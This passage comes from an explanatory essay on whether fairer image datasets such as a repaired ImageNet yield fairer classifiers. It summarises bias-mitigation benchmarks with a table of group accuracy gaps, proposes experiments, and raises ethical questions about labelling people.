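Sony's collection is meant for testing models, not training them, and the repaired ImageNet has over a thousand times as many pictures. Sony's collection shows that auditors can work without scraped photographs of people, but it doesn't yet show that developers can train models without them. People also consent only to a stated purpose, as the exhibition of the JAFFE photographs showed.

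### Does fairer data give fairer models?

*VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 methods of training fairer models on biased data. In one test, a classifier had to recognise blond hair in a set of faces where hair colour and gender matched 90% of the time. The researchers scored each method by its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the combination of hair colour and gender it handled worst. The best method that used gender labels in training reached 89.0%, and the best without them reached 84.9%. Methods that used information about which attribute caused the bias generally did better. To use these methods on ImageNet's person categories, developers would need the demographic labels that its curators withheld.

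Several methods for correcting bias failed when a dataset had two biases at once, and real photographs probably contain many more. One method scored 94.7% on birds whose background usually matched their type, but only 47.5% on cars where both the background and a nearby object gave misleading cues.

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, asked whether such methods do better than an ordinary model whose settings someone has chosen carefully. A developer can close a gap by making the classifier worse for the group it served best, so they looked for methods that do no harm:

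error for group a, new method ≤ error for group a, ordinary training

for every group a. Many of the specialised methods did not reliably beat the ordinary model. The table shows the average accuracy gap between groups, in points, for ordinary training and two changes to the data. Resampling evens out how often the classifier sees each group, and augmentation alters the training pictures at random, for example by rotating them or changing their colours.

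| What the classifier predicts | Groups compared | Ordinary | Resampling | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavy hair | Men and women | 6.76 | 6.98 | 6.80 |
| Gender | White people and others | 2.26 | 2.56 | 2.34 |
| Ethnicity | Men and women | 0.87 | 1.90 | 1.44 |
| Whether a face is visible | Men and women | 4.31 | 4.48 | 3.78 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Younger and older | 4.11 | 3.52 | 4.99 |
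| Malignant skin condition | Lighter and darker skin | 2.92 | 3.62 | 2.51 |
| Land bird or water bird | Land and water backgrounds | 2.87 | 4.98 | 3.14 |

(For the two skin tests, the gap is in AUC multiplied by 100.)

Resampling narrowed the gap in only one of seven tests. This gives little support for balancing a dataset by reusing or removing pictures, as ImageNet's proposed website would do. It doesn't count against collecting new pictures, because resampling adds no information about how the smaller group looks.

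Tan and colleagues recommend augmentation and say it consistently improves parity. By this measure, it narrowed the gap in only two of the seven tests. But it raised overall accuracy in all seven and accuracy for the worst-served group in six, so its main effect was to help everyone. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Larger image-text models weren't reliably fairer. Between the smallest and largest versions tested, the average gap fell from 10.5 to 3.2 points for Google's Gemma 3 but rose from 3.9 to 7.3 points for the open model LLaVA-1.6.

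The classifier that predicts ethnicity has the smallest gap in the table. With ordinary training, its accuracy for men and women differed by only 0.87 points, so it was nearly fair by this measure. It assigned each face to one of seven ethnic groups and was correct about two thirds of the time. Closing the gap between men and women would not show that there are seven ethnic groups, that a face reveals which one a person belongs to, or that software should be guessing. Rebalancing can't test these assumptions, because every fairness score in the comparison is calculated as if the labels were correct.

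### What would settle it

For objects, an experiment could separate the effects of pictures and categories. Researchers would train the same type of network on three datasets of equal size: one with the usual mix of countries, one with new pictures balanced across countries, and one with those balanced pictures sorted into categories that people in those countries drew up. They would tune all three networks with equal care, since Tan and colleagues found that tuning affects fairness, and test them on new photographs that residents had taken and named themselves. If balanced pictures alone closed the gaps, the mix of pictures would be at fault, and the repairers would be right about objects. If the gaps closed only with the new categories, the critics would be right that the taxonomy matters.

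A similar test could replace imageability ratings for people. Volunteers would say whether a label such as "debtor" or "vegetarian" applied to them and send photographs taken in the same plain setting. If a classifier trained on photographs of some volunteers did no better than guessing on photographs of the rest, there would be no good reason to keep the label in an image dataset.

Even if a classifier passed its tests, that would not settle whether anyone should use it. The more accurately software could identify people's religion from their clothes, the more useful it would be to a government that wanted to persecute them, and equal error rates for every religion would not protect them. Twelve graduate students decided which of ImageNet's labels were acceptable, and a larger or more varied group might have decided differently. It is also a question of values whether the people in the pictures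 should have a veto, and which uses of a label justify applying it to someone who hasn't agreed.
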